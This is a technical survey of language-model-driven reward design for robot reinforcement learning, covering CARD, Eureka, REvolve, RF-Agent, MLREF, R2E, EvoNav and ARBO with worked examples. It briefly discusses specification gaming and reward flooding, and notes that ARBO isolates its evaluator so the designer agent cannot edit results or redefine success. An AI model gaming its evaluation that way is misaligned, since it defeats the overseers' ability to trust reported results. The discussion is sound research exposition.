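CARD also tests whether a revised reward ranks successful attempts above failed ones, which Sun and colleagues call Trajectory Preference Evaluation. It stores trajectories (step-by-step records of attempts by earlier policies), notes which ones succeeded, and recalculates their rewards with the new function. In the strict form of the test, a reward passes if every success has a higher average reward per step than every failure. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if it ranks the success higher in more than 80% of the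 comparisons. If the reward fails, CARD skips the training run and shows the designer model a success and a failure that the reward ranked wrongly.

A toy case has two stored trajectories. In the successful one, the robot reaches the cube, grasps it, lifts it halfway and lifts it fully, and the episode ends after these four steps. In the failed one, the robot grasps the cube at the second step and holds it on the table until the tenth. Both candidate rewards give 0.5 for each step the robot holds the cube and differ only in the weight on lifting.

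| Weight on lifting | Success: rewards per step | Success: total and average | Failure: total and average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 | 1.65 and 0.41 | 4.5 and 0.45 | Fails |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 3 and 0.75 | 4.5 and 0.45 | Passes |

CARD compares averages because failed attempts often collect more reward simply by lasting longer. But training maximises the return, not the average per step. With little discounting, a policy trained on the second reward would still earn more by holding the cube on the table than by finishing the task. Comparing totals as well is therefore worthwhile wherever success ends the episode. In this example, the successful attempt has the higher total only if the weight on lifting is above 2.

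An example from Sun and colleagues shows that the check can catch a bad revision without leading straight to a good one. One reward for lifting a cube gave a successful attempt an average of −1.64 per step and a failed one −0.17. In response, the designer model raised the weight on lifting from 2 to 10 and halved two penalties. The averages became −0.82 and −0.08. The failed attempt still scored higher because the reward for lifting came only in the last steps, too late to make up for the earlier penalties.

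CARD writes one candidate at a time and revises it twice, so it needs at most three training runs per task with a single seed. Eureka, as Sun and colleagues ran it, writes 16 candidates in each of six rounds, which could mean 96 runs. One run on the slowest task, pushing a chair, took 4.1 hours on one graphics card, so training the candidates one after another would take about 12 hours with CARD and almost 400 with Eureka. CARD also used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000. It still matched or beat Eureka on all 12 tasks and the reference rewards on 10. Most of the saving comes from writing fewer candidates, because the ranking check can prevent very few training runs when there are only two revisions.

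In exchange, CARD can't choose among many candidates in each round. This matters when a revision makes things worse, as a third revision did on two of the nine tasks where Sun and colleagues tried it. The ranking check also needs at least one stored success, so it can't help on a task where every early policy fails. It covers only behaviour that earlier policies have shown, so a reward can pass even if it encourages a new kind of specification gaming.

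### Comparing rewards with what people prefer

Dividing attempts into successes and failures also hides differences that people care about. A car that stays parked and a car that crashes both fail to arrive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared the two cases under nine published driving rewards, using only arithmetic. Seven of the nine gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway than to one that never left its parking space.

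They also calculated how much risk each reward tolerates. Suppose a completed drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. If the car completes a trip with probability p, driving has a higher expected return than parking when

10p − 50(1 − p) > 0,

which means p > 5/6. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. For 10-kilometre trips with crashes at the halfway point, this is one crash every 55 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes, although one of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

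These comparisons are two of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Two others also reveal definite flaws: shaping without a guarantee that it is safe, and loopholes that trained policies exploit. Of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, 13 used shaping, for example by penalising lane changes, which could discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian. The remaining four checks are for warning signs: outcomes that the reward leaves out, outcomes that it counts twice, an incomplete description of the problem, and tuning the reward by trial and error until the policy looks right, which an automated search does by design.

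Some of the checks are hard to carry out. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that looking for unintended incentives by hand is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Comparing pairs of trajectories is easier to automate. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

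σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the reward and a person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means every pair is reversed.

The paper's driving example uses the returns above and includes a fourth option, a driver who completes 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10%. The expected return is 4, so the reward ranks this driver above staying parked, but a person would probably prefer to leave the car parked. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping, a safe way to give hints, doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution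 of states.

Computing the coefficient requires a person to rank trajectories, but perhaps not many. In a small grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for that world. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficient.

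Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. For 15 pairs of trajectories, everyone could see each trajectory's return and which of the two an expert preferred. Six participants also saw the coefficient, updated after each change. Policies trained with those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were so small that the size of this difference is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the coefficient, which lets a program fit a reward directly to people's preferences.

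## Revising the reward from training results

Once a reward has passed its checks, training results can guide its revision. Eureka trains a policy with every candidate reward that runs, then gives the designer model a written summary of the results for writing the next candidates. The original 2023 experiments used GPT-4 as the designer model.

### Eureka's loop

Eureka needs a task description, the environment's source code and a program that computes the task score. One search runs as follows.

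1. The designer model writes 16 candidate rewards from the same prompt, independently of one another.
2. Eureka trains one policy with each candidate, using PPO, and computes the policy's task score.
3. It picks the candidate with the highest score in the round. If that score is also the highest in the search so far, Eureka stores the candidate as its current answer.
4. It adds the round's best reward to the prompt, with a summary of how training went, and asks for 16 improved versions.
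5. After five rounds, it returns the stored answer.

A search therefore takes up to 16 × 5 = 80 policy-training runs. Because a single search can get stuck improving a mediocre reward, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches for each environment, for a total of up to 400 runs. They then trained five new policies with the final reward to evaluate it. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics cards.

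Writing many candidates at once also protects against faulty code. Even if half of all candidates crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is only 1 in 65,536. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, the first round contained at least one reward that ran.

Each round starts from the previous round's best reward, even if an earlier round produced a better one. To save space, the prompt includes only that reward and a summary of its training results, so the designer model has no record of rewards from two rounds ago. The best reward found so far is stored, so a bad round wastes computation but can't replace it.

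### Reward reflection

Ma and colleagues call the summary reward reflection. The task score measures how well the policy did but doesn't show which parts of the reward helped. Reading the code doesn't show this either, because the same reward can work well with one learning algorithm or set of hyperparameters and badly with another. Eureka therefore records the value of every reward component at regular intervals during training, along with the task score and the length of the episodes. For each of these, the designer model receives a list of about ten values and the maximum, mean and minimum.

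As in CARD, the prompt asks the model to rescale oversized components and to modify or drop any whose values hardly change. It also tells the model to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate is always near zero, and to go through the components one by one before writing any code.

### A round on the button-pressing task

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* illustrates the loop with a round on Meta-World's button-pressing task, where policies trained with eight different rewards had success rates from 0% to 89%. This version of Eureka used Claude Opus 5 to write eight candidate rewards per round instead of 16, and trained each policy for a million steps.

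Eureka kept the best reward, A, and dropped the other seven. It then showed the designer model how A's components, including "reach", "press" and "center", had changed during training, and the model revised A into A'. The study uses this revision to illustrate that most generated rewards are weighted sums, and that later rounds mainly adjust the weights and other coefficients without changing the structure.

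In this round, selection mattered more than revision. Someone who asked for a single reward could have received any of the eight, including the worst, which scored 89 percentage points below A. Revising A could add at most 11 points. Revision can help more on tasks where even the best first attempt usually fails.

### Reading the component curves

Ma and colleagues published several training logs with the reward code before and after each revision, so readers can check what each edit did. The table gives values from four of these logs. The catching and kettle examples come from a variant of Eureka that starts from an expert's reward instead of a generated one.

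| Task | Logged quantity | First value | Second value | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching an object | Distance from target | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| | Angle from target (radians) | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| | Task score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Turning an object in one hand | Rotation reward | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| | Task score | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 |
| Humanoid running | Velocity reward | 1.05 | 6.33 | 204.21 |
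| | Posture reward | 3.26 | 3.31 | 3.27 |
| | Task score | −0.05 | 1.18 | 3.67 |
| Pouring from a kettle | Right-hand distance | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| | Left-hand distance | 1.47 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| | Pouring reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | Task score | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A reward component may stay constant during training because the policy cannot influence it yet, already satisfies it, or is optimizing larger rewards instead. In the catching task, one hand throws an object to the other, and the object should arrive at a target position and orientation. The angle between the object's orientation and the target orientation stayed at about 2.2 radians (126 degrees), the average for two random orientations, so the policy had apparently learned nothing about rotation.

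GPT-4 pointed out the flat curve and proposed making the reward more sensitive to rotation. The expert's reward was exp(−10d − 0.2r), where d is the distance from the target and r the angle. GPT-4 changed it to exp(−12.5d − 0.1r), which increased the weight on distance but halved the weight on rotation, the opposite of what it had proposed. Success still rose from 33% to 64%, probably because the task score checks only whether the object is within three centimetres of its target. When the task score ignores what a flat component measures, it is reasonable to remove the component. GPT-4 did this in the humanoid search, where one component had stayed at zero throughout training.

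When **a component levels off early**, the policy has usually learned all it can from that component. The designer can make the component steeper near the target, so that the last bit of progress earns more reward, or add a component for the next stage of the task. But a component can also stay level while the policy is still improving. In the hand-turning task, the hand gets a new target orientation each time it reaches the old one, and the task score counts successes in a row. The rotation reward barely changed after the second log entry, while the score rose from under 1 to almost 9. Each success resets the error, so the average reward can stay level even as the hand reaches its targets more often.

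GPT-4 kept the rotation reward and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. But the formula wrongly shrinks the penalty as the speed increases, from nearly 1 just above the limit of 5 radians per second to below 0.01 at 5.5. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43. Eureka trains only one policy per candidate, so a difference of this size may be due to the random seed.

One component of a reward can dwarf the rest, as velocity did in a reward for a humanoid. The velocity component was exp(v), where v is speed in metres per second, and the posture component was exp(h), where h is torso height in metres. At the speed the humanoid reached, about 5.3 metres per second, running 0.1 metres per second faster added about 20 to the reward per step, while raising the torso by 0.1 metres added only 0.3. GPT-4 changed the two components to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10), which reduced the ratio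 between these gains from about 60 to about 5. It also added a penalty for large motor commands. The task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

A reward component that is much larger than the others doesn't always need rescaling. It does little harm if it measures the goal itself and is small enough at the start of the task for the others to matter. For example, one of Eureka's best rewards, for opening a drawer, contains the component exp(20x), where x is how far the drawer is open in metres. At the 0.39 metres that count as success, this component is about 2,400, while the other two, for reaching and gripping the handle, are at most 1 each. When the drawer is closed, the opening component is only 1, so the other two can still guide the hand to the handle.

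**A reward that rises while the task score stays flat.** The policy is then earning reward for something other than completing the task. In the kettle task, one hand should hold a kettle and the other a bucket, and the kettle's spout has to reach the bucket. The expert's reward was

reward = 1 + P − R − L.

R and L are the summed distances from each hand's five fingertips to its handle. The pouring reward P is 0.5 − 2d when R and L are both below 0.7, and zero otherwise. Here d is the distance between the spout and the bucket's handle.

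Between the first and last log entries, the average reward rose from −1.40 to −0.23, but the success rate stayed at zero. R settled at about 0.4, while L stayed near 0.85, above the limit of 0.7, so the pouring reward was mostly switched off. A possible reason is that the formula makes P negative whenever the spout is more than 0.25 metres from the bucket, so gripping both handles too early would have reduced the reward.

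GPT-4 changed P to 1 − d, multiplied it by 5 and greatly reduced the weight of the hand distances. Gripping both handles now raised the reward at any distance up to a metre. Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 11% for the expert's reward and 91% for the revision. The prompt called for a complete rewrite when the success rate was near zero, but new coefficients were enough here. GPT-4's explanation mentioned only that the pouring reward was small, not that it could be negative.

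A program can also check for such patterns. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the program warns the designer model if the average reward in a trial run is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak to guide exploration. In longer trials, it also checks whether the success rate has stopped improving. On the paper's grid-world tasks, a trial lasts 500 episodes, and the model can revise the reward up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes.

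The first warning is meant to catch what the paper calls reward flooding, in which small bonuses add up until they outweigh the goal. Suppose an agent that must unlock a door gets 0.01 for every step it carries the key, and 1 for reaching the goal. Carrying the key for 300 steps earns 3. The usual edit is to give the bonus only once, when the agent picks up the key. This is possible because the paper's reward functions have a small memory that lasts for one episode. The warning needs a clear definition of success, which the running-robot tasks lack. On those tasks it raised false alarms that made the revisions worse, so the researchers switched to a warning based on the trend in the return.

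These curves also leave out much of what a policy does. Lee and colleagues point out that different failures with similar scores look the same in Eureka's summaries, so the summaries gave the designer model no sign that the robot that threw its package needed correcting.

### How Eureka compared with expert rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with the Isaac Gym simulator, and 20 came from a benchmark for pairs of five-fingered hands. They report that Eureka outperformed the expert rewards on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. That count appears to include ties, because in the detailed results they describe Eureka as equal or better on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the other 20.

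To average over tasks with different units, the researchers used a normalised score:

normalised score = (Eureka − Sparse) / |Human − Sparse|.

Each name stands for the task score of policies trained with that reward. Human is the expert reward, and Sparse is the task score itself used as a reward. If Sparse reaches 2, Human 6 and Eureka 8, the normalised score is 6/4 = 1.5, a gain of 50% over the expert. The average gain was 52%. Before averaging, Ma and colleagues limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3. The upper limit kept a few extreme successes, such as the drawer reward's score of almost 12, from dominating the average. The lower limit favours Eureka, since any task on which it did worse than Sparse would count as 0 rather than as a negative score.

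Ma and colleagues tested parts of the loop in two experiments. In one, the designer model saw only the task score during training, without the component curves, and the average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger on tasks with more variables to observe and control. In the other, a single round of 32 candidates did worse than two rounds of 16 on both benchmarks. With 32 training runs, revision therefore worked better than more first attempts, but the comparison was not repeated with all 80 runs. The evidence from later matched tests is weaker. The BIRD study found no clear benefit from component feedback and diminishing returns from further rounds.

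Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' own PPO hyperparameters, which put Eureka at a disadvantage because people had tuned them to make the expert rewards work well. They scored each training run by its highest task score among ten checkpoints, which raised the reported figures, and then averaged over five runs. They did this for every method, but taking the highest score may have helped Eureka more because its training curves were less smooth than those of the expert rewards.

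Eureka could also test up to 400 candidate rewards per environment against the task score. This favours rewards that got a lucky run, although the five new policies trained at the end partly correct for it. Nobody recorded how many attempts the experts needed, but one of their rewards still contains disabled code from earlier versions, so they probably went through some trial and error too.

The variant that starts from an expert's reward did better than both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka on every task in that experiment. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at choosing which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward. The kettle example fits this because the expert had picked sensible distances but combined them in a way that discouraged the robot from gripping both handles.

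Eureka's 2023 scores probably understate what the same loop can do with today's designer models. Ma and colleagues found that the weaker GPT-3.5 lowered Eureka's scores, though it still matched or beat the expert rewards on most Isaac tasks. *MLREF* (2026), which builds rewards from a pool of reusable modules, compared newer models. Of all the changes it tested on three tasks, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o caused the largest drop, larger than removing reflection. Eureka's 28.6% figure for reflection applies to GPT-4, and a stronger model may depend on the component curves more or less than GPT-4 did.

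### Pen spinning

For some tasks, a good reward isn't enough on its own. Ma and colleagues used two stages to teach a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen through a repeating sequence of poses. First, Eureka found a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers trained a policy with it. They then continued training that policy with the same reward, but used the poses of the spin, in order, as targets.

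The finished policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the first-stage policy nor one trained on the spin from scratch could complete a single cycle. Ma and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of rapid pen spinning on such a hand. The result depended on both the reward, which Eureka designed, and the two training stages, which people chose.

### Revising a reward from a person's comments

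Ma and colleagues replaced the reward reflection with a person's comments for goals that are hard to score with a program, such as running with a natural gait. In each round, the designer model wrote one reward, and the person described in everyday language what the trained humanoid did.

The first policy moved forward in squat jumps. The second alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, and the third hopped on one foot. When GPT-4 revised the reward to stop the hopping, it dropped the penalty for a low torso that it had added a round earlier. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore it.

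Here, too, the code didn't always match its description. GPT-4 labelled one component a penalty for jumping with both feet off the ground. The component counts zeros in two entries of the robot's observation, but according to the environment's code, those entries hold joint forces, not foot contacts.

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the policy from this process and one of the policy from Eureka's best automatic reward. Fifteen preferred the policy whose reward had been revised from comments, although it ran more slowly, with a forward velocity of 5.58 compared with 7.53. Eureka had selected the automatic reward for speed alone, so the selection did not favor a natural gait. All 20 students compared the same two policies, so the study does not show how often such comments help.

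## Searching over many candidates and giving the model tools

Eureka revises only the best reward of each round and discards the other 15, though each required a full policy-training run. A discarded reward may contain a useful component that the best one lacks, or may need only a small correction, so later methods try to reuse these rewards. They differ in which past rewards they keep and in how the designer model uses them to write new ones.

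### An evolving population

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) borrows the island model from evolutionary computation. Several small populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange members, so that one early success doesn't take over the whole search.

1. GPT-4 writes 16 rewards. REvolve trains and scores a policy with each, then assigns the rewards at random to 13 islands.
2. To make a new reward, it picks an island, favouring those with a high average score. It then picks one or two parents there, favouring high scorers.
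3. Half the time, GPT-4 changes one component of a single parent (mutation). Otherwise it combines the best components of two parents (crossover).
4. REvolve trains and scores 16 new rewards in this way. Each one joins its parents' island if it scores at least as high as the island's average.
5. Now and then, rewards migrate between islands. After seven generations, REvolve returns the policy with the highest score.

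The fourth step keeps rewards that Eureka would drop. For example, an island with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 accepts a new reward that scores 0.52, even though it isn't the best. But crossover has few rewards to combine at first, because when 16 rewards are placed at random on 13 islands, about two-thirds of the islands start with one reward or none.

The scores can come from a program or from people. In the human version, ten people per generation each compared 20 pairs of short videos, and the Elo rating system converted their choices into scores. Participants also ticked boxes for what looked good or needed work, and GPT-4 received this feedback when it revised a reward.

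New evaluators then compared the final policies on three tasks. In a driving simulator, REvolve's policy reached a rating of 1575, close to a human driver's 1586. Eureka, with the same kind of human feedback, reached 1499. On the usual Elo scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka means winning about 61% of comparisons. For a running humanoid, the gap was only 29 points, or about 54%. Hazra and colleagues used only two random seeds throughout, so the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. When they used REvolve's best driving reward to train a new policy in heavier traffic, the car lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 99 for Eureka and all 1,000 for the human driver.

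One generation of driving policies in REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, so seven generations take about two weeks. REvolve makes most sense for goals that people can judge but can't easily program, such as careful driving, and for projects that have the compute for about a hundred training runs.

### Tree search

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree. A reward's children are the rewards that the designer model wrote by revising it. To decide which reward to revise next, they use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against neglected ones. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly moves to the child s with the highest value of

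UCT(s) = (Q(s) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ · (√(2 ln(N(p) + 1) / N(s)) + σ(v(s))).

Q(s) is the branch's value, based on the task scores of the reward and its descendants, and Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values so far. N(s) counts visits to the branch and N(p) counts visits to its parent, so the square root is large for branches that the search has rarely visited. The last term uses v(s), the designer model's own rating of how well the reward matches the way an expert would do the task, on a scale from −1 to 1. The function σ (softmax) turns these ratings into positive shares that add up to 1. The weight λ starts at 0.4 and falls steadily to zero, so the search explores early and concentrates on the best branches later.

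Suppose the root has three branches. The search has already expanded A, and B and C are single rewards.

| Branch | Value Q | Visits N | Model's rating v | UCT at λ = 0.4 | UCT at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 |

For B, the first term is (0.4 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5. The parent has 10 visits, so the square root is √(2 ln 11), or about 2.19, and B's share of the ratings is about 0.38. At λ = 0.4, the total is 0.5 + 0.4 × (2.19 + 0.38) = 1.53, and the search picks B even though A has the higher value. Late in the search, at λ = 0.1, it would pick A.

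RF-Agent now writes eight children for B. Two change its structure and two change only its weights. Two more borrow components from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the tree. One draws on the series of revisions that led to B, and one must differ from the existing rewards. After training, B's value moves towards that of its best child:

new Q = 0.3 × old Q + 0.7 × best child's Q.

If the best child scores 0.7, B's value rises from 0.4 to 0.61, just above A's.

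The designer model also rewrites its description of each reward once the code runs, because later prompts use the descriptions and the original one may not match the code. When Gao and colleagues removed the descriptions altogether, the score fell by 20% on Ant, a running task, and by 35% on a task where a robot hand turns an object.

With a budget of 80 rewards on seven Isaac Gym tasks and GPT-4o-mini as the designer model, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 1.70, compared with 0.63 for Eureka and 0.67 for the automatic version of REvolve, on a scale where the expert reward scores 1. With the stronger GPT-4o, RF-Agent scored 2.68, Eureka 2.00 and REvolve 2.03. Eureka with GPT-4o therefore beat RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini, and upgrading the model is much simpler than replacing the search method.

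At eight rewards per expansion, a budget of 80 rewards allows at most ten expansions, so the selection rule is used only a few times. Gao and colleagues raised the budget to 512 for ten harder tasks with two robot hands, from the Bi-DexHands benchmark. On three of these tasks, including stacking blocks, Eureka and REvolve reached less than half the expert reward's success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. A search took about 40 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Tree search is best suited to a budget of several hundred runs on a task where early rewards score poorly and may need several revisions before they work well.

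### Changing the structure and the weights separately

A reward can have sensible components and still fail because of its coefficients, as the kettle example showed. *R⋆* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) treats structure and coefficients as separate problems, first evolving the structure of the reward and then fitting its coefficients.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) rebuilt R⋆ from its description to compare it with other methods. In each round of this version, the designer model writes 12 rewards by improving the best one or by adding or removing a component, and four more by exchanging components between two parent rewards. Five critics, also supplied by a language model, then compare recorded behaviour in pairs. R⋆ fits the reward's parameters to their choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which was also used to rank the Gran Turismo drivers, and retrains policies for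 the top two rewards.

The toy example from CARD's ranking check shows how fitting changes the weights. The successful attempt held the cube for three steps and earned 1.5 units of lifting reward. The failed one held it on the table for nine steps. With weights of 0.5 for holding and 1 for lifting, their totals are 3 and 4.5, so the success has only an 18% predicted chance of being preferred. If the critics prefer the success, fitting raises the lifting weight without requiring a training run. At a lifting weight of 4, the totals are 7.5 and 4.5, and the probability is 95%.

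Li, Hao and colleagues report that R⋆ outperformed strong baselines and human-designed rewards. The rebuilt version's results were far less even. With 128 rewards per task, it had the best score of six methods at catching an underarm throw (85%), but never succeeded when the hands were side by side. Its average over ten tasks was the lowest of the six, though this may be partly due to the rebuilding. The approach suits tasks where people or models can name the right components but not their sizes, and where training is slow enough to make fitting on stored behaviour worthwhile. It can't help much if all the stored attempts fail in the same way.

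### Reusable modules and specialised roles

When a model rewrites a whole reward, it may lose a part that worked. GPT-4, for example, dropped the humanoid's penalty for a low torso. *MLREF* guards against this by storing each component as a named module with its own description.

In each round, the designer model proposes three versions of the module pool. It can add, delete, modify or completely rewrite modules. MLREF builds a reward from each version and trains a policy with it. MLREF then discards versions that score too far below the best score so far and merges the rest. If two versions contain a module with the same name, it keeps the one from the higher-scoring version. If no version is good enough, it goes back to the previous pool and shows the designer model what failed.

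MLREF sets the weights by combining the model's judgment with the correlation between each module's value and the task score during training, allowing for a delay. It also gives rarely used modules a bonus to make them more likely to be used again. Correlation is an imperfect guide to usefulness. In Eureka's hand-turning log, the rotation reward levelled off while the task score kept climbing, so correlation would have undervalued that reward.

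*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works with whole rewards and gives the designer model three roles. The Explorer looks at two good rewards and writes a different one. The Guardian makes small, stabilising changes to the best reward. The Evolver combines two good rewards and varies the result. All three draw on a shared pool of the five best rewards so far.

The first round has no roles. The next four rounds split the 16 candidates among Explorer, Guardian and Evolver as 12/2/2, 8/4/4, 4/6/6 and 0/8/8. On the hand-turning task, the Explorer's rewards averaged 4.9, the Guardian's 18.8 and the Evolver's 17.7. Keeping the split fixed throughout the search gave lower scores on all four tasks tested. So did using a larger pool, because it let weaker rewards become parents.

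Both methods report higher averages than competing methods at budgets of about 80 runs, but one task accounts for much of the difference. The expert reward succeeds only about 11% or 12% of the time at opening a cabinet. Scores are divided by the expert's success rate, so a perfect policy scores 8 or more on this task, while scores on most other tasks lie between 1 and 2. The last column below shows the published results without this task.

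| Comparison | Method | Average normalised score | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | REvolve | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| *MLREF*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | REvolve | 1.85 | 1.19 |
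| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent and R2E still lead in their own comparisons, by smaller margins, but MLREF falls behind Eureka. On ten further tasks with two hands, MLREF had the highest average success rate (71%, compared with 66% for Eureka) but was the best method on only two of them. MLREF's results also come from the best of three searches of 27 runs each, so a single search will probably do worse. The module pool looks most useful for rewards with many separate parts, where there is a real risk of losing one.

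In R2E's own tests, several small rounds of candidate rewards worked better than fewer, larger ones. On a task with a pen, one round of 16 rewards led to a 39% success rate, while five rounds of four (20 rewards) led to 60%. Five rounds of eight (40 rewards) reached 75%, compared with 65% for three rounds of 16 (48 rewards). The other two tasks showed the same pattern. More rounds can take longer, however, because they have to run one after another, whereas the candidates within a round can train at the same time.

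### Cheap screening before full training

All these methods still train a full policy for nearly every reward. *EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) instead tests rewards in three stages, each using more compute than the last. The task is to steer a robot through a crowd of up to 20 people.

The first stage trains nothing. It uses 100 stored scenarios, each with ten different attempts by a robot. Simple rules rank the attempts, with success counting most, then progress, then collisions. EvoNav also ranks them by the total reward that a candidate would have given, and measures the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

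ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of attempts and d is the difference between an attempt's two ranks. If a candidate's ranking of four attempts swaps the middle two, Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. CARD uses stored attempts to accept or reject a reward, while EvoNav tries to increase this correlation. It evolves eight candidates over ten generations, each taking minutes on an ordinary processor.

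In the second stage, EvoNav trains a small policy with each candidate reward for 8,000 steps, and the designer model revises the reward based on the results. It repeats this 16 times. The third stage has three rounds of full training, at ten million steps per policy. With eight candidates, the second stage uses about a million steps in total, a tenth of one full run, while the third uses 240 million.

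| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reference | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| After stage 1 | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| After stage 2 | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| After stage 3 | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Eureka reached 86.7% success and CARD reached 91.4%. Most of EvoNav's gain in success came before any full training run. The last stage mainly reduced collisions but increased timeouts. The final policy spent 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for the policy trained on the hand-designed reward, so it was worse in this respect.

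Screening like this works only if the same rewards do well in the screening tests and in full training. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that scores are spread similarly in all three stages, but this doesn't show that the same candidates scored best in each. The approach is attractive when a full run takes a lot of compute and short runs already give some indication of which rewards are better. Crowd navigation meets both conditions, but a task on which every policy scores zero for the first million steps doesn't meet the second, because the small policies would all look equally bad.

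### A workspace with tools

In the methods so far, a fixed program decides which past results the designer model sees. To measure how much this leaves out, Li, Tan and Wang logged a tree search on seven two-handed tasks. Of its 684 candidates, 77% (about 530 training runs) neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt, so the designer model never saw their details again.

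ARBO instead gives the designer model a folder of files and the tools to search it. The model works as an agent, meaning it issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. The folder contains the environment's code, every reward designed so far and a log of all results. For each reward, the log records the task score, the curves of the reward components and, if the code crashed, the error trace.

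1. An outside program tells the agent either to refine the best reward or to try something structurally different.
2. The agent uses a shell to look up what it needs. It might compare the scores, plot how one component changed, or read the error from a failed candidate.
3. It writes one or more new rewards and updates its notes with its evidence and one hypothesis per reward. It then commits everything at once with the version-control program git.
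4. An evaluator outside the agent's reach trains a policy with each reward and adds the results to the log.

Crashed and duplicate rewards count towards the budget too, so careless guesses have a price.

The agent can change its notes but not the log. Li, Tan and Wang compare this to Bayesian optimization, which keeps its measurements separate from its current beliefs about what will work. Suppose a reward for turning an object fails, and the agent notes that the rotation component is harmful. If a later reward succeeds with the same component, the agent can check the original curves and correct its note. If it had only its own summary, the mistake could affect every later round. The notes can also stay short because the log keeps the full record.

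Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach also prevents the agent from raising its score by editing the results or changing the definition of success. The agent can still write a reward that exploits a weakness in the task score, as can happen with any of these methods.

The agent doesn't decide when to explore and when to refine either, because it might keep refining its best reward for too long, and its notes contain no reliable measure of uncertainty. Under the outside schedule, it proposes new ideas in the first five rounds, then makes refinements. After 20 refinement rounds in a row without improvement, it proposes new ideas again for up to five rounds.

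### What the tools added

Li, Tan and Wang compared ARBO with five other methods, using the same designer model (MiniMax-M2.7) and the same number of rewards for each. They measured average success rates on ten two-handed tasks with 128 rewards each. ShinkaEvolve is a general system for evolving programs.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| ARBO | 91.8% |
| Eureka | 79.2% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 74.1% |
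| RF-Agent | 70.7% |
| REvolve (automatic) | 65.5% |
| R⋆ (rebuilt) | 64.0% |

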